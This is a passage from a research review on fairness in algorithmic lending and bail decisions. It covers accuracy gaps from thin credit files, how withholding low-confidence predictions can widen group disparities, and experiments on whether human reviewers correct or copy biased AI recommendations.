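| New model, all applicants together | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| New model, trained separately for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| New model, both groups given equal weight | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Using separate models for each group or weighting the groups equally left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that poor fit was not the main problem. Minority applicants' credit files were less informative. These applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two credit accounts, and the AUROC was 0.72 for people with that few accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes another default harder to predict.

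Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of types explained 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans didn't help. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these people's incomes may be less stable, in which case even a long credit history would leave much of the uncertainty.

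Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better modelling. Their machine-learning model used the same kind of information as a conventional score and raised the average AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.91. It improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's results, although Albanesi and Vamossy present it as contradicting them. A better model can help a disadvantaged group most and still predict less accurately for that group than for others. In the table, the new model improves on the commercial score slightly more for minority applicants (by 0.066) than for others (by 0.058), which closes about a seventh of the gap.

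The lost accuracy affects who gets a loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, lenders would approve 45.4% of minority applicants instead of 37.4%. That would close about half the gap with non-minority applicants, whose approval rate is 54.5%. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by less than one percentage point. These figures come from a model of the mortgage market that holds each group's actual risk of default fixed.

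The same model suggests that evidence from outside the score matters most for low-income applicants. If lenders used the score alone, the rate of mistaken rejections would rise from 6.2% to 12.6% among low-income applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.7% among other applicants.

Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, calculate that 2.7% of American adults had no credit record in 2020 and another 9.8% had a record that a common scoring model could not score. About one adult in eight therefore had no score to flag, which is in effect a withheld prediction.

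Thin files would probably lead to more flags among people like the mortgage applicants whom lenders rejected. Of those applicants, 36% later fell at least 90 days behind on some debt, which is inside the band that a 0.9-bit threshold flags. Blattner and Nelson did not calculate flag rates, though, and a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean more flags.

### What recalibration can and can't fix

Noise can cause miscalibration. A score of 650 from a thin file is weaker evidence than the same score from a thick one, so the best estimate for the person with the thin file lies closer to their group's average. A lender that converts every 650 into the same probability of default ignores this. Blattner and Nelson found in simulations that noise and differences in underlying risk could be enough to produce the differences between groups that are often attributed to biased scores.

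Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data to compare delinquency rates across racial groups at the same credit score. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people had a serious delinquency within four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. Bakker and colleagues note that later work by Blattner and Nelson found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, so the problem may depend on who applies.

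The obvious repair is to convert scores into probabilities separately for each group, using that group's own outcomes. This removes the flags that exist only because the stated risks are wrong, and adds the missing ones. At a score of 650 it would remove no flags, because all three groups' rates lie between 32% and 68%, but it would change the labels. With a 50% cut-off, the lender would call Black borrowers with this score "high risk" and white and Asian borrowers with the same score "low risk". American lenders could not use this repair, because the law forbids them to build race into their credit models.

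Recalibration also can't make a file more informative. If it keeps a group's members in the same order of risk, the group's AUROC doesn't change. A more informative file requires more evidence about the person, but Blattner and Nelson point out that people who get less credit from lenders build up less informative files, which makes it harder for them to get credit later.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proposes a way to identify the largest problem for a given model. It divides the shortfall of a model that abstains into parts, including irreducible noise, poor fit, too little data and a failure to rank cases correctly by confidence. The paper also warns that institutions could abstain strategically, using uncertainty as a pretext for not serving certain people.

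### Better average accuracy, wider gaps

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that unequal withholding often doesn't make the remaining predictions more accurate for everyone, a benefit that might lead a bank to accept it. They trained models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts, then withheld the predictions in which the models were least confident. Average accuracy rose in all five. The group with the lowest accuracy gained less than it would have if the same abstentions had been spread evenly across groups, and in one collection its accuracy fell.

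The task in the MultiNLI collection is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain negative words, so models learn to treat these words as a sign of contradiction and make mistakes when they aren't. With no predictions withheld, accuracy was 65% in the worst group and 77% in the next worst. Withholding half the predictions raised these figures to 75% and 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next worst.

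To explain this, Jones and colleagues look at how confident the model is when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no prediction to which the model gives probability p, they define confidence as

½ ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at 50% and rises as the model becomes surer. The margin is this number if the prediction is right, and minus this number if it is wrong. A threshold τ withholds every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's margins below m, the accuracy of the predictions that remain is

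[1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

Withholding low-confidence predictions removes a strip around zero from the graph of a group's margins. If most of the curve lies well to the right of zero, the strip contains most of the errors, and nearly all the remaining predictions are correct. If the curve is centred near zero, many confident errors lie to the left of the strip and are still shown. The invented figures below assume bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1, which withholds predictions made with less than 88% confidence.

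| Centre of the group's curve | Accuracy with nothing withheld | Share withheld | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 67% | 32% |

The second group loses more predictions than the first and gains less accuracy. The third group's accuracy falls, because the model is wrong about it more often than right and its most confident errors remain. This happened when a model had to predict hair colour from celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men, and the more confident the model was about them, the more likely it was to be wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves, withholding the least confident predictions raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

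Calibrating the model's confidence within each group would prevent the worst of this. At least 88% of the remaining predictions in the second group would then be right, instead of 68%.

However, the experiments define groups partly by the correct answer, such as blond men rather than all men. At a bank, the equivalent would be the members of a group who would repay. They all have the same outcome, so only a perfect model could be calibrated for them. The gaps might be smaller between groups defined by race or sex alone. But the people a bank wrongs by refusing are those who would repay, so the finding is still a reason for concern. Jones and colleagues also measured only the predictions that stayed on the screen, not the decisions people would make about the rest.

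One remedy is to train models to reduce the errors of whichever group is doing worst. In the study, this made accuracy more similar across groups before any withholding, and withholding then improved the worst group's accuracy in all five datasets. This training requires knowing each person's group, which lenders may not know or may not be allowed to use. It also can't add missing information to a thin credit file. A milder version, giving both groups equal weight, did almost nothing for the credit models.

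*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low penalises small subgroups. Its method instead abstains only when the data for a subgroup contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions, so a lack of data alone is not a reason to abstain. The paper also cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a model forced to decide every case can't always meet certain standards of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, so abstaining in the right cases can make a system fairer.

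A bank could also give each group its own threshold so that all groups have the same flag rate, an option that *Knowing When to Defer* leaves to future work. A flag would then mean different things in different groups, because an applicant with a 35% risk might get one in the first group but not in the second.

### Four outcomes for a flagged case

The harm from unequal flag rates depends on how officers respond to a flag. Sargeant and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In their court example, a strict sentence corresponds to refusing a loan and a light sentence to granting one.

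| Flagged prediction | Officer agrees | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ("low risk") | Loan granted | Loan refused |
| Adverse ("high risk") | Loan refused | Loan granted |

The main danger is that a flag will lead a loan officer to refuse an applicant labelled "low risk", who would probably have got the loan without it. When an officer agrees with a flagged "high risk" label, they would probably have refused the loan anyway. A flag gives an officer who is already wary of an applicant, or of applicants like them, a respectable reason to refuse. A refused applicant also loses a chance to build up the record that would have made the next prediction more certain.

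Overriding an adverse prediction could help the same groups if the officer knows something that a sparse file leaves out. Sargeant and colleagues don't expect this to happen often, given how lenders have used overrides, which a later section describes. A borrower who can't repay a loan also ends up worse off, so granting one isn't always a benefit.

### How even-handed officers can widen a gap

A simple formula shows how flag rates and overrides combine. It is an illustration, and all the figures used with it are invented.

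Change in a group's adverse rate = f[(1 − a)u − av]

Here f is the share of the group's predictions that the bank flags, and a is the share of those flagged predictions that are adverse. The flag makes officers overturn an additional share u of the favourable predictions and v of the adverse ones.

In a group of 1,000 applicants with a flag rate of 10%, 100 predictions are flagged. If half of those are adverse, u is 0.2 and v is 0.1, officers refuse ten people they would have accepted and accept five they would have refused, so the refusal rate rises by 0.5 points. In a second group with a flag rate of 25% and the same values otherwise, it rises by 1.25 points. The second group's increase is 0.75 points larger, even though officers treat flagged applicants from both groups identically.

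The table assumes that the group with more flags also had the higher refusal rate to begin with.

| a | u | v | Change at a 10% flag rate | Change at a 25% flag rate | Gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.5 points | +1.25 points | Widens by 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 points | −1.25 points | Narrows by 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 points | −1.0 points | Narrows by 0.6 |

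The officers in the last row behave like those in the first, but the gap is narrower because most flagged predictions in the last row are adverse, which gives officers more refusals to reverse. The value of a depends partly on the cut-off for the label. If labels used the cost-based cut-offs from the previous section, every flagged prediction would be adverse at the bank and favourable at the court. Flags could then only reduce refusals at the bank and add detentions at the court. Both changes would be mistakes by the institutions' own costs, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that decisions are better.

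The formula also applies to withholding predictions, with u and v as the additional shares of favourable and adverse predictions that officers would contradict if they couldn't see the prediction. These shares will probably be larger than with a flag, so the same difference in flag rates could change the gap more, in either direction.

Equal flag rates would not protect a group from officers who treat its members differently. Suppose the bank flags 10% of both groups, half of the flagged predictions are adverse, and officers overturn 10% of those adverse predictions in each group (v = 0.1). If officers also overturn 20% of the flagged favourable predictions in one group and 40% in the other (u = 0.2 and 0.4), refusals rise by 0.5 percentage points in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The bank would miss this difference if it monitored only flag rates.

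## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased advice

An unprejudiced loan officer will still discriminate if they follow a model that scores applicants lower for being foreign. Regulators hope that human reviewers will correct such biases, but reviewers may miss them or add their own bias to a prediction that had none. Researchers have tested for both problems, sometimes after warning reviewers, having them decide before seeing the prediction, or testing them for unconscious bias.

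### Professionals told that their AI might discriminate

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a small loan they would repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

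The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the applicants' results: a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. About a third of the professionals worked with each kind, and the rest worked alone. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not. Both groups also saw a table of the characteristics their AI favoured.

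Without AI advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI and became a preference for men when they used the generic AI. The result for nationality is less clear-cut. The fair AI did not reduce the bias, and professionals who used the generic AI discriminated against Italians, in line with its recommendations.

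The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. A weak influence was therefore enough to reverse the gender bias. People's ordinary mistakes partly cancel out because some help women and others help men, whereas a grade that always favours men pushes every choice between a man and a woman in the same direction.

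### A warning without a control group

The researchers' statement about the generic AI resembles the *Loomis* caution that COMPAS may disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. The experiment therefore comes close to testing a discrimination warning on people who make such decisions for a living. But everyone who used the generic AI received the warning, so nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. Without it, they might have followed the generic AI more often than the fair one, which would mean the warning worked. Researchers would need to test each AI with and without the statement to find out.

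The simplest reading is still that the statements made little difference. One group read that their AI might lead them to discriminate, and the other read that theirs would prevent discrimination, yet both relied on the advice equally. The generic AI's higher accuracy (about 91% compared with 85%) might have offset the warning, but the professionals got no feedback that would have shown them the difference. Warnings also left decisions unchanged in the bail experiment on the *Loomis* cautions.

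However, the test is less sensitive when people rely little on the AI. If people choose the higher-graded applicant 55% of the time, a warning that halved the AI's influence would lower that figure only to about 52.5%.

The professionals also had reasons to disregard the warning. The experiment paid them for picking good performers, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did by choosing for themselves. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The warning included no such guidance, only a statement that the advice might be discriminatory.

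The screen gave each characteristic its own grade, such as two plus signs for being male and two minus signs for being female. In principle, reviewers could therefore have removed the bias themselves by ignoring the grades for gender and nationality and weighing the other four. But this takes effort on every pair, while a bank can leave those two inputs out of the model once, as the researchers did for the fair AI.

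*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a fuller account of the experiment, cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only people who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. If this holds more widely, a warning may help most when people are already alert to bias.

### How a fair prediction can serve a prejudice

The same report describes an argument by the economist T. A. Khan that even an unbiased AI could make discrimination worse. Suppose a manager will hire a woman only if her work is worth at least two points more than a man's. A woman whose work is worth 7 competes with a man whose work is worth 6. If an AI reveals both values exactly, the manager sees a lead of one point and hires the man. Without the AI, the manager has to guess, and may overestimate her lead enough to hire her.

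The size of the effect depends on how inaccurate the manager's guesses are. If the errors in the estimated lead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the woman has a 31% chance of getting the job without the AI and none with it. But a woman with a lead of three points has a 69% chance without the AI and is certain to get the job with it. So accurate predictions hurt women who are slightly better than their rivals and help those who are much better.

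Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect by asking the professionals beforehand which characteristics they preferred. The professionals' choices reflected these preferences, including among those who used the fair AI. But the preferences mattered no more with an AI than without one, so there was no sign that fair predictions had made anyone discriminate more. This is fairly weak evidence against Khan's argument, because Khan assumes that people use the AI's estimates and these professionals used them very little.

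### Recruiters who copied the AI's bias

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants up to four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

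Participants had to choose more candidates from one racial group than the other, so the researchers could measure how often white candidates were in the majority. Each participant first chose without an AI, then with three sets of recommendations that the researchers had made up. One set was neutral and the other two favoured the same racial group, one moderately and one completely. The moderate bias either copied the rates at which real language models had preferred white candidates or reversed those rates to favour the other group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

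| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and were only slightly less biased than the AI when it was extreme. For low-status jobs, they favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 14% of the time when it recommended none. A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection from its bias. Even those who called its recommendations poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended no white candidates than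 when they saw no recommendations.

The task made copying easy to justify, though, because four candidates were equally good and participants had to leave one of them out. In the European experiment, applicants differed in several ways that mattered to the professionals, which may be one reason they followed the AI so much less. These participants also received no warning. The researchers told them only that the study was about whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and saved time.

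They also had little chance of noticing the bias. An unbiased AI that picked two of four equally good candidates at random would recommend both white candidates one time in six, so one such set of recommendations is weak evidence of bias. The bias becomes visible only over many decisions, and a reviewer who judges them one at a time may never notice it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which could reveal such a pattern.

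### A test of unconscious bias before the decision

Wilson and colleagues also tried using an implicit association test as a reminder, as employers do in diversity training. In the test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "white" shares a key with "high status" than when it shares one with "low status" is thought to associate being white with high status. About half the participants took the five-minute test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards.

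The University of Washington's press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) states that bias "dropped 13%" among participants who took the test first. The paper's results are more tentative. Participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs. The effect of taking the test first depended on the job's status, and this overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

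The 13 points measure a shift away from racial stereotypes, averaged over all the choices, including those made without recommendations, so they don't measure resistance to the AI either. The paper doesn't report that taking the test first made people follow the AI less. A reminder about one's own prejudice can counteract the AI's bias only if the AI has the same prejudice. When the recommendations for a high-status job favour Black candidates, for example, a participant who leans against the stereotype moves towards the AI's choice.

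Participants may also have changed their answers because they guessed the study's purpose. The researchers hid it, but someone who has just spent five minutes sorting racial groups by status can probably work it out. A recruiter who takes the test once a year would have less reason to think about it when reviewing applications weeks later.

### Different responses to the same risk score

Bias can also come from the reviewer. Before their experiment on detention and loan decisions, Green and Chen tested how people respond to a risk score that does not use race. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 online participants to estimate the chance that defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested if released. Each participant judged 25 defendants, and some also saw a model's estimate. The model used the defendant's age, type of offence and criminal record. Participants read those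 facts too, along with the defendant's race and gender.

The researchers measured the score's influence as a weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that participants moved from the unaided estimate towards the score. They took the unaided estimate to be the average among other participants, who never saw the score. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about the same for defendants of both races (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). Green and Chen call such differences "disparate interactions".

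The gap in influence was about 26%, but most of the upward adjustments were small. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, participants raised their estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That difference of about one point was statistically significant when the researchers counted each prediction separately, but not when they counted each defendant once.

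A second measure compares participants' estimates with the score. Participants matched the score in 41% of cases for both groups. For Black defendants, they went above it in 30% of cases and below it in 29%. For white defendants, they went above it in 22% and below it in 37%. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the researchers controlled for other facts about the defendant. Participants went above the score for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

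A judge could do this without thinking about race, and a warning about racial prejudice might not help, because the judge would see nothing wrong with giving weight to a criminal record. It would be more useful to tell the judge what the score already includes and ask them to depart from the score only for other reasons.

Seeing the score still made participants less likely to give a high-risk rating to defendants who then kept to the terms of release. For each race, the improvement closed about 39% of the gap between unaided people and the model. But a large difference between the races remained, with participants who saw the score making this mistake for about 18% of the Black defendants and 9% of the white ones.

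### Which format left the least bias

Later in 2019, Green and Chen tested whether a different way of presenting the score would help. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, they recruited 1,156 people to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants, with 40 cases each. Besides a group with no score and a group that simply saw it, they tested four formats:

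- The answer form was already filled in with the score, and participants could change it.
- Participants gave their own estimate first, then saw the score and answered again.
- An explanation listed the facts that had notably raised or lowered the score.
- Participants learned the true outcome after each case.

The loan data did not include race, so the bias results cover only the defendants. The table covers the plain score and the two formats that differed from it most. Accuracy is one minus the squared error, averaged over all cases. People without a score reached 0.750, and the model alone reached 0.803. The last column shows how much further above the score participants' predictions were, on average, for Black defendants than for white ones.

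| Format | Accuracy | Racial gap in departures from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.774 | 2.3 points |
| Own estimate first, then score | 0.782 | 0.6 points |
| Score, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 4.1 points |

No format removed the bias. In every one, participants on average predicted higher risk than the score for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it also influenced participants more if the defendant was Black. Deciding first reduced both gaps the most. It cut the gap in the table by 74%, and the remaining gap was just short of statistical significance. It cut the gap in the score's influence by 82%, from 0.38 to 0.07, but the remaining gap was still significant.

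The second reduction is harder to interpret because the researchers measured influence differently in that format. When participants made an estimate before seeing the score, the researchers compared the final answer with that estimate. In the other formats, they used the average estimate of people who never saw a score. If someone's first estimate was already too high because the defendant was Black, comparing the final answer with it leaves that bias out. The figures in the table don't have this problem because they compare final answers with the score in every format.

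Deciding first may have reduced the gap by bringing people's predictions closer to the model's, since anyone who copies every score exactly has a gap of zero. Participants were more accurate in the formats where they matched the score more often, and most accurate when they decided first. Fogliato and colleagues also found that people who decided first ended up closer to the tool's predictions. If this is the explanation, deciding first protects defendants from the reviewer's bias but not from the model's. With an AI that favours men, deciding first could make reviewers favour men more.

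Explaining the score did not remove the bias, although it should have discouraged people from counting a criminal record twice. Showing the outcomes made it worse. After learning the first outcome, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, apparently because each defendant either did or did not break the terms of release, so that even a correct estimate of 30% looked wrong. Feedback worked better in the experiment with coloured dots, where the display made the right answer almost certain.

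Participants couldn't tell how accurate the model was on the cases they saw, even when they learned the outcomes. In the earlier experiment, they also couldn't tell how fairly it treated the two races. A reviewer who can't detect these problems will have trouble correcting them, no matter how the screen presents the score.

### Dutch civil servants after a scandal

People may also choose which advice to follow according to whom it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10, which came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest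 score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typically Dutch surname in some versions and, in others, the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

The researchers ran this version with members of the public in March 2020 and with civil servants in February 2021. The figures cover participants of Dutch descent.

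| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Public, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

For the two sources combined, members of the public followed the low score 12.3% of the time for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% for the Dutch one. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Nearly all of the difference comes from advice by consultants. When the advice came from the algorithm, about 22 of 189 people followed it for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and about 23 of 216 for the Dutch one, which is no real difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both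 sources, because the contrast between consultants and the algorithm could be due to chance. But the experiment gives little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the low score 5.0% of the time for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% for the Dutch one. A few weeks before they took part, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials then manually checked the cases it selected. They wrongly accused large numbers of families, many of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

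A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, it worked as a far more vivid warning than a line of text on a screen, since it showed which groups had suffered and what the officials had done wrong.

Other explanations are hard to rule out, because there was no similar survey of civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may differ from the public in training or outlook, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among professional officials. They may also have given the answers they thought looked best, especially as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The reversal was about as large for consultants' scores as for the algorithm's,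 so they were probably reacting to the teacher's name and not to the use of an algorithm.

The civil servants also showed a separate distrust of algorithms, following the algorithm's score 4.8% of the time and the consultants' score 8.6%. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance, which suggests that publicity about the scandal caused the distrust. Neither reaction shows how long the effect would last, or whether officials would behave the same way with real cases and nobody watching.

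### Overrides of flagged cases

None of these experiments flagged uncertain predictions, and Sargeant and colleagues say research is still needed on how flags affect overrides in different groups. This matters because reviewers can use a flag as an excuse to refuse someone, and prejudice can most easily affect decisions in close cases. In Khan's example, the manager would reject a woman who leads by one point but not one who leads by three.

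A bank could measure this by adding unflagged predictions to the trial on past applications proposed earlier. Suppose officers overturn 10% of favourable predictions for both groups when there is no flag, but 30% for one group and 50% for the other when there is one. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference in the flag's effect at the usual 5% significance level would need about 125 flagged and 125 unflagged decisions for each group, or 500 in all. If officers overturned 40% of flagged predictions for the second group instead of 50%, the test would need about 2,000. The bank would need a separate set of decisions for adverse predictions. Both sets would have to be larger if the same few officers made all the decisions, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.

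## Overrides in courts, lending, child welfare and admissions

The answers people gave in those experiments didn't decide whether anyone went to jail or lost a job. Records from courts and public agencies show what professionals do when the decisions are real. The studies of these records describe no display of how uncertain each prediction was, so they can't show how people respond to flags. But flags and friction improve decisions only if people know when to depart from a prediction, and real overrides help show whether they do.

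### A recommended default in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky judges set bail by phone within a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which came from a 12-question checklist and predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June, a new law made the risk level a compulsory part of the call. The law also recommended that judges require no money for release if the level was low or moderate, as it was in about 90% of cases. Judges who overrode this recommendation faced only very light friction, because they had to give the officer a reason but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

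In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) measured the effect of recommendations by comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail, which required no money, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%.

Most judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant but still changed their decisions. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that overruling a tool has a personal downside, since a judge who follows the recommendation can blame the legislature if the defendant commits a crime after release. In a revision of the paper, Albright (2025) allows for judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them, and still finds that the recommendation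 made lenient bail 30–40% more common for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient bail also became more common for people with a minor charge and no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk. However, these results can't distinguish fear of blame from willingness to do what the legislature asked.

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at about the same rate.

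Most of the racial difference in overrides reflected differences between judges. When Albright allowed for how differently judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone. In an invented example, one judge sees 95 white and five Black defendants, and raises the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants, and raises it by five points for both. Across the two courts, the rate rises by 14 points for white defendants and seven for Black defendants, although neither judge treats the groups differently.

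Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to give them less political protection. The pattern could also reflect differences between rural and urban courts, because it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for them. In either case, warning each judge about personal prejudice would do little to reduce most of the gap.

Overrides remained common after the law. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. Judges had to give a reason for overriding it, but a stock phrase was enough, so the requirement evidently did little to stop them. According to *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), the law changed how judges set bail but increased pretrial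 release only slightly, and the changes faded over time.

### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

The Kentucky results show how often judges departed from a recommendation, but not whether they were right to. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined that question with 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges read a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and the facts behind the scores. The report also contained details the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and the study mentions no warning or extra step. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

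A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they compare her choices with releasing the 85% whom the algorithm scores as safest. The better choices are those that lead to less misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests among the people released.

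The algorithm would have released some of the defendants whom judges detained, and nobody knows whether those defendants would have missed court or committed other misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about them. It is 98% if all the detained defendants would have behaved well and zero if all of them would have committed misconduct.

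Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, so the outcomes for a judge who released nearly everyone showed how nearly all defendants would behave if released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100% release to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant were released. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score.

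| Who goes free | Share of defendants | Misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm would release | Just over 80% | 13.8% (estimated) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimated) |

The judges' decisions led to an average of 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have if it had released the same share of defendants. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

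The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The first and last rows of the table can both be right only if the people whom judges detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, well below the rate among those they released. But judges detained such a small share of defendants that an error of one point in the 14.7% shifts this 9% by about six points. The margin of error around the 69% is therefore wide, from roughly 41% to 97%, while the range for the 2.4 points is only about 1.4 to 3.4.

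The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so the difference probably lies in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. Judges who beat the algorithm on misconduct also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct.

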